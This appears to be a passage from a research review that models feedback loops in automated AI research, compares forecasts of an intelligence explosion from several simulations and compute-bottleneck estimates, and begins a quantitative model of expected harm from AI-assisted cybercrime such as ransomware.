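For today's partly automated research, Cunningham and colleagues need values for all three factors. When growth is steady, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, by the same reasoning as for experimental compute in the previous section. They assume that efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too, since laboratory staff grows 2- to 3-fold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. The return to research, λ/β, is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, close to the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used.

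*c* is 6.5, so the loop strength exceeds 1 if *u* is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because capability here is the exponential of the ECI, *u* is roughly the proportional gain in research effort from one ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had found no clear productivity gain from AI in engineering. More recently, Anthropic staff reported a 4-fold gain in a survey. Spread over 16 points, a 4-fold gain is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6. To reach the threshold, the same 16-point increase would have had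 to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

### How reliable is 0.6?

The 4-fold gain is the weakest input. It is the staff's own assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a 2-fold gain would halve the loop strength to about 0.3. Writing code faster also does not increase research output proportionally, because experiments still take compute and time.

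Another method in the same paper also suggests a lower *u*. If a laboratory divides its research budget efficiently, *u* equals the share of the budget spent on running AI models for research, multiplied by a factor γ that measures what an index point is worth in extra AI researchers. Existing estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. For *u* to be 0.09, the laboratory would then have to spend 29% to 58% of its budget on running AI models. To reach the threshold of 0.15, it would have to spend 51% at the higher γ and slightly more than its whole budget at the lower one. No laboratory publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. But the γ estimates are old and combine two studies of different tasks, so this check is rough as well.

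Errors in the efficiency estimate could push the result the other way. Using the 10-fold estimate of yearly efficiency growth instead of the 3-fold one would make the return to research 2.1 and the loop strength about 1.2, above the threshold. But changing that figure alone is misleading because, as the previous section showed, faster efficiency growth fits the past record only if each unit of effective compute is worth fewer index points, which lowers *c*. The product of the two factors depends only on how many index points a year come from better methods. The next table applies this to three combinations from the previous section that fit the record equally well, with research effort still tripling every year.

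| Index points per unit of ln(effective compute) | Points a year from efficiency | *u* needed to reach the threshold | Loop strength if *u* is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 10.0 | 0.11 | 0.8 |

All three stay below 1, so the conclusion is somewhat more robust than the individual inputs. It would not hold if nearly all recent progress had come from better methods and the 4-fold gain were real.

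The figure of 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If *u* rose linearly from zero over the 16 points, its latest value would be twice the average, or about 17% per point, which is over the threshold. If the productivity gain were 2-fold, the latest value would be only 9%.

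OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than 3-fold a year, and estimates of the return to research from older data may no longer apply.

METR, where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a research note and identifies the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. METR does not rule out a substantial acceleration. The numbers are reasonable grounds for thinking that the research loop was, on average, below the threshold between early 2025 and mid-2026, but they are little help in predicting where it will be in 2027.

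### What a loop below the threshold still does

Even a loop strength of 0.6 can greatly increase growth, as long as something outside the loop keeps growing. The formula for this effect follows from Cunningham and colleagues' equations, but they do not report it.

Suppose that hiring and new experimental compute make research effort grow at the rate *x*, while training compute stays constant. Better AI adds *u* × *c* times the growth rate of efficiency, so

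growth of research effort = *x* + *u* × *c* × growth of *A*.

In the long run, the growth of *A* is λ/β times the growth of research effort. Substituting the first equation into this relation gives

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × *x* + 0.6 × growth of *A*,

because (λ/β) × *u* × *c* is the loop strength. Collecting the terms in the growth of *A* yields

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × *x* / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 × (λ/β) × *x*.

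Without feedback from AI, the growth rate would be (λ/β) × *x*, so the loop multiplies it by 2.5. Adding up successive rounds of improvement gives the same number. The initial improvement counts as 1, the improvement it makes possible as 0.6, the next as 0.36, and so on, and the sum approaches 2.5. If a laboratory permanently doubled its human staff and experiments, and the return to research were 1, efficiency would eventually be 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as high as it would otherwise have been, compared with twice as high without the feedback.

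Growth in training compute raises capability directly, and higher capability speeds up research. The long-run growth of effective compute is therefore also 2.5 times what it would be without the feedback loop.

These long-run effects assume constant elasticities, and growth takes time to reach its new rate. If a loop strengthens from 0 to 0.6, growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a higher constant rate. During the transition, the data look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. If hiring and compute stopped growing, the difference would become visible, because growth would fade at a loop strength of 0.6 but keep speeding up at a strength above 1.

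Near the threshold, the multiplier is very sensitive to loop strength. It is 1.4 at a loop strength of 0.3, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9, so an error of 0.1 in loop strength matters far more at the top of this range. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In the long run, the growth rate would triple at a loop strength of only about 0.67, if loop strength started at zero and outside inputs kept growing at the same rate.

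### Research and money together

The analysis so far has treated compute as coming from outside the loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for systems in which several stocks grow and each can speed up the others. Their condition uses a matrix of elasticities instead of a single total elasticity. Each row shows the percentage change in one stock's absolute growth when each of the stocks, one at a time, is 1% larger.

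Take a made-up example with algorithmic efficiency and compute, and a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5).

| | 1% more efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of efficiency improvement | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Pace of compute additions | +0.5% | +0.5% |

With compute fixed, the elasticity of efficiency's own loop is 0.6, so growth in efficiency fizzles out. With efficiency fixed, compute has only its own 0.5 and fizzles out as well. (The 0.6 in this table is a total elasticity. It equals the loop strength defined earlier only if past discoveries make new ones neither harder nor easier, so that β is 1.)

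Now suppose both grow, efficiency by 6% and compute by 5%. The pace of efficiency improvement rises by 0.6 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6%, and the pace of compute additions by 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5%. Each pace rises by 1.1 times as much as its stock, so both growth rates go up. The factor 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the largest factor by which it can scale up a set of changes while keeping their proportions. Growth accelerates by itself when this eigenvalue is greater than 1.

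In the example, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 only because both cross-links are present. If efficiency did not help to pay for compute, the lower-left entry would be 0 and the eigenvalue would drop to 0.6, however strongly compute helped efficiency. When two stocks each have an own loop below 1, the product of the cross-links must exceed the product of the amounts by which the own loops fall short of 1. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 exceeds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

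The stocks can also belong to different companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several developers and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is. A measurement at one company, such as the survey at Anthropic, could then miss a threshold that the industry had crossed.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to AI but leave estimating the economic part to future work. A rough calculation suggests that this part matters. If additions to training compute are proportional to revenue, and other economic links are ignored, their equation implies that growth speeds up by itself only if the strength of the research loop plus 6.5 times the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability exceeds 1. With a research loop of 0.6, revenue would have to rise by about 6% per ECI point.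 AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI rose 14 to 15 points, which is nearly 8% per point. Taken at face value, that growth brings the sum to about 1.1.

This probably overstates the link, because some of the revenue came from customers who were only beginning to use what AI could already do. The loop also has long delays, which affect how soon growth accelerates but are not part of the condition. But the finding that feedback is below the threshold applies to a loop with fixed compute. In a model where revenue is spent on compute, feedback can cross the threshold with the same research estimates.

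Forethought also considers hardware loops more likely to sustain acceleration than software alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the loop is strong enough at about 50% for software by itself, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for the production of more chips. All three estimates assume that AI has already automated the research.

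Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express their threshold as the share of tasks that are automated. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the work, they report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector of the economy, including research, would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

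The formula behind the 13% assumes that abundant AI work can make up for a shortage of work that only people can do, which many economists would contest. If human tasks are bottlenecks instead, each additional AI worker contributes less and the feedback weakens as it continues. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but calculate that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

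### Why an acceleration may stop

A loop strength above 1 today may not stay above 1 next year, because elasticities change as a system grows. The clearest case is the bottleneck from the first section, where AI improves only one of two necessary procedures that initially use equal compute. At first, a 1% improvement in that procedure raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the procedure is ten times as efficient, a further 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, because the other procedure now uses almost all the compute.

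A loop that includes this link can weaken very quickly. If the loop strength starts at 1.2 and nothing else changes, it falls to 1 once the procedure has become 1.4 times as efficient, by which point overall efficiency has risen by only about a sixth. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and it ends unless AI also begins to improve the neglected part.

Ceilings have a similar effect. If the low-level programs that run a chip's calculations achieve 50% of the chip's theoretical speed, perfecting them can at most double efficiency, adding about 4.5 index points. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the distance to the fundamental limits of computational efficiency as one of three main influences on how an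 acceleration unfolds, along with the initial boost from automation and the returns to further research.

AI may be especially likely to produce spurts, because it probably helps most where results are easy to check. A developer can test within minutes whether a program runs faster, but learning whether a new model design works at full scale requires a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect bigger gains in tuning existing systems than in designing new ones. They also note that AI agents working on their own often make quick progress on an optimisation problem and then hit diminishing returns.

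Laboratories may also lack people with the judgment to choose research directions, compute for experiments, or good training data. Nobody knows how easily AI researchers could make up for a lack of experimental compute, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to estimate this as inconclusive. The scale-dependent progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured would add another limit. If better algorithms help only when training runs grow, then *c* falls towards zero at constant compute, and the research loop breaks however good AI becomes at research.

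In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, when research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on each other. Rising research difficulty can later end the acceleration. Even a brief acceleration could still matter a great deal, because a gain of 20 index points equals the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Why an acceleration may be narrow

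Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help with AI research from the "broad" ones that determine AI's effect on the economy. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the threshold condition for efficiency, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

Growth in broad capabilities also accelerates if efficiency gains continue to carry over to them. Suppose the total elasticity for efficiency is 1.1, so efficiency accelerates, but the elasticity linking efficiency to broad capability falls by 0.2% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The relevant sum is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capability slows down. This could happen if larger training runs and better algorithms were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, while progress on less well-defined work depended on data that is hard to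 collect.

The boundary is unlikely to be this sharp. Results in mathematics and most programming are easy to check, as they are in AI research, so these fields might accelerate along with it. A narrow acceleration would also bring in less money to fund further growth, because customers pay for what AI can do for them, not for its skill at improving itself.

The distinction determines whether faster AI research brings harm closer in a model of risk. A scenario step that requires finding flaws in software may well depend on the capabilities that accelerate, but one that requires practical laboratory skill or long-term persuasion may not. A model with a single capability variable would speed up both equally. Cunningham and colleagues do allow for spillovers. A narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress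 into broad progress.

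## What do full simulations of the feedback loops predict, and why do they disagree?

A simulation can run several feedback loops at once, change their strength as AI improves, and estimate when the outcome will occur. This approach goes back to a compute-centric model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with his settings, and predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated data on compute and algorithms.

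Four later simulations show how widely the results can differ. The AI Futures Model simulates AI development from the present to superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reduces that model to its essential parts. The other two are the software model of Davidson and Houlden and the growth model of Davidson and colleagues, both mentioned briefly in the previous section.

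| Model | What better AI speeds up | What the modeller sets from outside | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Coding, then the choice and interpretation of experiments | Growth of compute and human staff | Full automation of coding around 2030 (median) |
| METR | A rising share of research tasks | Growth of compute and human staff | Over 99% automation of AI research in 2032 (median) |
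| Davidson and Houlden | All software research, from the first day | Compute, at a constant level | 57% chance of three or more years' progress within one year |
| Davidson and colleagues | Research in several sectors, and the output that pays for it | Share of tasks AI does in each sector | A singularity within six years |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the models answer different questions. The AI Futures Project and METR forecast when AI will take over AI research. Davidson and his co-authors start from a given level of automation and calculate what follows, so their "within six years" is counted from that starting point and doesn't conflict with a forecast of "2032".

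### When AI takes over coding

Coding is the first of three stages in the AI Futures Model. The project extends METR's record of time horizons and guesses the horizon at which an AI system could replace a developer's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. It then adjusts the trend for three things. Growth in compute and staff will probably slow as chips, money and electricity run short, which flattens the curve. AI help with research steepens it. The project also expects each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last, because an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and the curve must steepen at some point to reach it.

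The forecast is very sensitive to this last correction. METR reports that changing its parameter alone can move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model, replaces the steepening curve with a plain exponential, the date slips five years, to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030. He is just as unsure what time horizon the milestone requires, and asks whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a hundred-year horizon is needed.

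Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland both adjusted the model's output to make their own forecasts. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 80% range runs from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. Both forecasts date from December 2025, and Kokotajlo expected to revise his within a few months, probably towards earlier dates.

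The project's own earlier model shows how much the choice of equations can matter. That model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025, and its median settings put a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model puts the same milestone in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

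| Change from the *AI 2027* model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item corrects an error. In the old model, AI that permanently doubled research output would also permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate instead jumps and then drifts back, leaving efficiency at a higher level. The old model also had a bug that overstated the contribution of intermediate AI systems. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that these corrections changed their views more than the new evidence from the same months did.

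The last item in the table is the bottleneck researchers disagree about most. It accounts for about a fifth of the shift, even though the project assumes a fairly mild version of it.

### Large gains from weak feedback

METR's model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out time horizons altogether. Its core is two equations. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency, *L* for human researchers, *C* for compute and *f* for the share of research tasks that AI can do, the first is

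d*A*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *A*^(1−β).

This is the Jones equation from the earlier sections with a new term for automation. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same staff works on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. Kwa assumes that automated tasks are done so fast that they never hold up the work, but that no amount of AI labour can replace human labour on the rest.

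The second equation sets the share of automated tasks:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*₅₀ / (*C* × *A*))^*v*).

Here *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* is the speed of automation. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. For values of *v* in Kwa's range, effective compute must rise by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to take the automated share from 50% to 73%.

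Kwa starts the simulation in January 2026, with AI able to do 25% to 50% of research tasks and efficiency growing 5-fold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He calls the parameter values educated guesses and says he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours. The median date for over 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's introduction and mid-2032 further down. In most simulations, efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035, and research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold.

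Feedback accounts for little of this. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, near the middle of Kwa's ranges, raising AI's share of the tasks from 40% to 99% increases human labour per remaining task 60-fold but research output only 2.3-fold, because 60^0.2 is 2.3. Three years of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year increase research output 7.4-fold.

The loop strength from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, 1% more efficiency adds about *v*% to the human labour on each remaining task, so the loop strength is α × *v* / β. This is about 0.1 with mid-range parameter values and 0.78 with the most favourable ones. Even 0.78 is too low for efficiency to accelerate by itself in this model, which Kwa presents as a deliberately conservative choice.

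Efficiency gains as large as those in the simulations don't require accelerating growth. At the initial rate of 5-fold per year, efficiency would grow about 2 million-fold in nine years, which is in the upper part of the simulated range. A forecast of transformative AI in the 2030s therefore does not by itself imply strong feedback.

The date depends most on β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on *v*, the speed of automation. A β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. Slow automation pushes it past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. The relative weight of labour and compute hardly matters, since both grow fast. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

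That conclusion depends on his ranges, which can't be tested against historical data. As Kwa points out, AI did very little AI research before 2025, so the main effect in the model is missing from earlier data.

### After AI does all the research

The AI Futures Model goes further than METR's by giving AI a second skill, which the project calls "research taste", meaning the ability to choose directions, select promising experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding lets a laboratory run experiments sooner, and better research taste helps it get more out of each one. The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to an AI system whose research taste matches the best human researcher's, at which point human researchers are obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

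The distinction matters because gains in coding eventually stop helping much. Once writing code takes almost no effort, a laboratory is limited by the compute it has to run that code. In the model, gains in judgement keep helping until they reach those ultimate limits. The fastest simulated takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in judgement, without extra compute or coding, make each doubling of AI's boost to research come sooner than the last.

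Whether this happens depends on whether AI's judgement improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With the project's median settings, the improvement falls slightly short, and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. But the settings are so uncertain that doublings speed up in 38% of simulations. The estimate of how fast judgement improves is based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures, which is indirect evidence at best.

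Davidson and Houlden study the same period with a simpler mechanism. They begin when AI can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in research labour. They hold compute constant from then on. "Software" in their model is the level of AI methods, and it doubles whenever an improvement is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. The simulation repeats three steps:

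1. Software doubles, and the clock advances by the current doubling time.
2. The next doubling time is the old one multiplied by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).
3. The return to research, *r*, falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its ultimate limits.

The exponent *p* describes how much a larger workforce speeds up research in the short run. When *p* is 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, a 23% increase. The sign of the exponent in step 2 depends on *r*. Doublings speed up while *r* is above 1, the threshold from the previous section, and slow down once it is below 1.

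Under Davidson and Houlden's median settings, software doubles every three months before full automation. Automation then makes progress 8 times as fast, which cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The return to research starts at 1.2, and the limits are 44 doublings away.

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Return to research (*r*) | Days for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
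| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 0.76 | 12 |
| 24 | 10.0 | 0.55 | 29 |

The acceleration ends in less than three months and shortens the doubling time by only 14%. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past AI progress to compute, so they would count this as a little over three years of overall progress. If the pace just after the first-day jump had continued all year, software would have doubled 32 times, so the speed-up in this run comes mainly from the jump rather than from the compounding afterwards.

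If *r* had stayed at 1.2, however, the successive doubling times would have added up to 11 months, and software would have become infinite by then. The result therefore depends on the assumed distance to the limits, which is the setting Davidson and Houlden know least about. They estimate that training such an AI system would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. They then add 4 to 10 further orders of magnitude for better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's, and say the exercise involves a fair amount of guesswork.

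The full simulation draws the initial speed-up from the range 2 to 32, *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, and the distance to the limits from 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Two variants of the model, one that includes time for retraining new models and one that approaches full automation gradually, gave similar results. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to at most one significant figure.

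The median *r* of 1.2 shows why the figures need this caution. The best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because a more efficient method also allows a more capable model, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training phase. They lower it to 3 because experimental compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer make the easy discoveries that larger hardware brings, and to 1.2 because returns worsen over time. Each step is defensible, but the result is just above the threshold, and a slightly different judgement on any one step would put it below.

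Doubt remains even with more recent estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress after full automation would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This projection assumes there are neither the falling returns in Davidson and Houlden's model nor any bottlenecks outside it.

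The two models disagree less than their medians suggest. The medians fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but both models give wide distributions that straddle it. The AI Futures Model also lets compute keep growing, so AI can still reach superintelligence after the software loop has faded. With Lifland's settings, the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is 26% in under a year and 43% in under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because of two effects the model leaves out. AI could also speed up the design and production of chips, and laboratories could shift to research that needs less compute.

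### When hardware and the economy join the loop

Davidson and colleagues model such links by simulating an economy with several sectors, where research in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which then help software researchers. In a second loop, higher output pays for more research.

In the simulation from the previous section, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy still reaches a singularity (the point at which quantities in the equations become infinite) within six years. This small amount of automation outside software is enough because of the way the feedback loops combine.

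The two-stock condition from the previous section requires the product of the cross-links to exceed the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Suppose software research has an elasticity of 0.6 and the rest of the economy 0.5. The shortfalls are then 0.4 and 0.5, so two equal cross-links would each have to be stronger than about 0.45. If automation raises the software elasticity to 0.9, its shortfall drops to 0.1 and cross-links of 0.23 are enough, because software research that is closer to sustaining itself needs less help from elsewhere. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

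Constant compute is therefore a strong assumption in Davidson and Houlden's model, as they say. But feedback through hardware and money is slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. A developer could go through the whole software acceleration in the table above before any new chip factory opened.

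The simulation also assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks. It doesn't estimate how likely that is or when it might happen, which is the hardest part because nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Can more AI researchers make up for scarce experiments?

The most important dispute about a software-only acceleration is over compute for experiments. Better AI multiplies the number of researchers but doesn't add chips. If a million AI researchers share the compute that a thousand people used before, most of them may have to wait to test their ideas.

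Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. A common formula for research effort, with equal weight on experimental compute *K* and research labour *L*, is

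effort = (½ *K*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The next table keeps compute at 1 and lets labour grow.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.87 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 6.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 13 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | about 100 | 2 |

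If researchers and chips are substitutes, a thousand times as many researchers can do hundreds of times as much research on the same chips, but if the two are strong complements, they do not quite twice as much. In that case, another million researchers would add almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the threshold once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, λ/β has to exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. At σ = 1 with equal weights, labour gets only half the weight, so λ/β has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, software growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. If they did, a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

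These conditions are for endless growth, but a finite acceleration can also be large enough to matter. The σ = 0.87 column uses the median value in the AI Futures Model. At that value, research effort has a ceiling of about 100 times its starting level (with the equal weights used here), and a 10-fold increase in labour gives nearly the same result as at σ = 1. METR's model and Davidson and Houlden's both set σ to exactly 1. None of these three simulations treats the inputs as strong complements, so all three would overestimate the contribution of AI researchers if the right-hand column were closest to the truth.

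Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the laboratories responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. A regression on 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, gave a σ of 2.58, well inside the range in which software growth could explode.

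Another estimate from the same data assumes that the relevant input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models, rather than raw compute. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though computation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

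The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every laboratory and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate, cited in the first section, is that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but any change over time would distort both results. It could invalidate the second, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

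The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the new result as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions, a σ below 1 would rule out a software-only explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

Sceptics argue that ideas for large models eventually have to be tested on large models. A method that works in a small run may fail in a big one, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the most valuable improvements deliver their full benefit only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the best models by the same factor, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same. Training runs for some models also currently take three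 months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

Critics of this view reply that a laboratory with abundant labour could design each experiment more carefully, catch bugs before they waste a run, and predict large-scale results from many small tests. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and AI might get better at it. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a laboratory that can learn from runs a thousandth of the full size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed ability to extrapolate would not change the conditions for an explosion, but one that kept improving would raise the ceiling. The AI Futures Project's "research taste" has the same effect, since it raises the value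 of each experiment rather than the number of researchers waiting to run one.

Davidson and Houlden also argue from past progress. Laboratories have far more compute than they did a few years ago, but their best models have also grown, so they can't run more full-size experiments than before. Software has still improved quickly. Davidson and Houlden also consider experiments much less of a bottleneck for improvements made after the main training phase. They therefore lower *r* only from 4 to 3 to account for the loss of compute growth.

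The historical record does not settle whether the number of large experiments limits progress, because the number of researchers has grown too, and nobody knows what would happen if it grew a thousandfold while the number of large experiments stayed the same. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still called the evidence mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question of this bottleneck to future research.

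Even where the simulations agree on σ, they differ on the more basic question of how much a laboratory would slow down if it lost compute. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Davidson and Houlden's median settings imply a 50% slowdown. METR's ranges imply 70% to 87%, so compute matters far more in Kwa's model and additional AI labour far less. Laboratories could test this by giving some teams a tenth of their usual compute for a few months and comparing the results. Whitfill and Wu similarly plan to measure σ with randomised trials of research inputs.

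## How does rising capability multiply expected harm in a misuse scenario?

The simulations in the previous section forecast what AI will be able to do, but not how much harm people will do with it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate that harm for cybercrime. Their nine models come from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and attack. The attackers range from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state agency that steals military designs. For each case, the model gives the expected economic damage per year without AI, with the AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical stronger AI.

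### Four factors and a chain of steps

All nine models have the same core:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

One of them covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues start with 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected harm without AI is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed plausible to them.

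AI could raise any of the four factors. Because the factors multiply, raising each by half multiplies harm by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5.1. Adding the four 50% gains would give an increase of 200%, which only triples harm. In the ransomware example, harm reaches $518 million, compared with $307 million if the gains are added, so interaction between the factors accounts for about half of the total increase.

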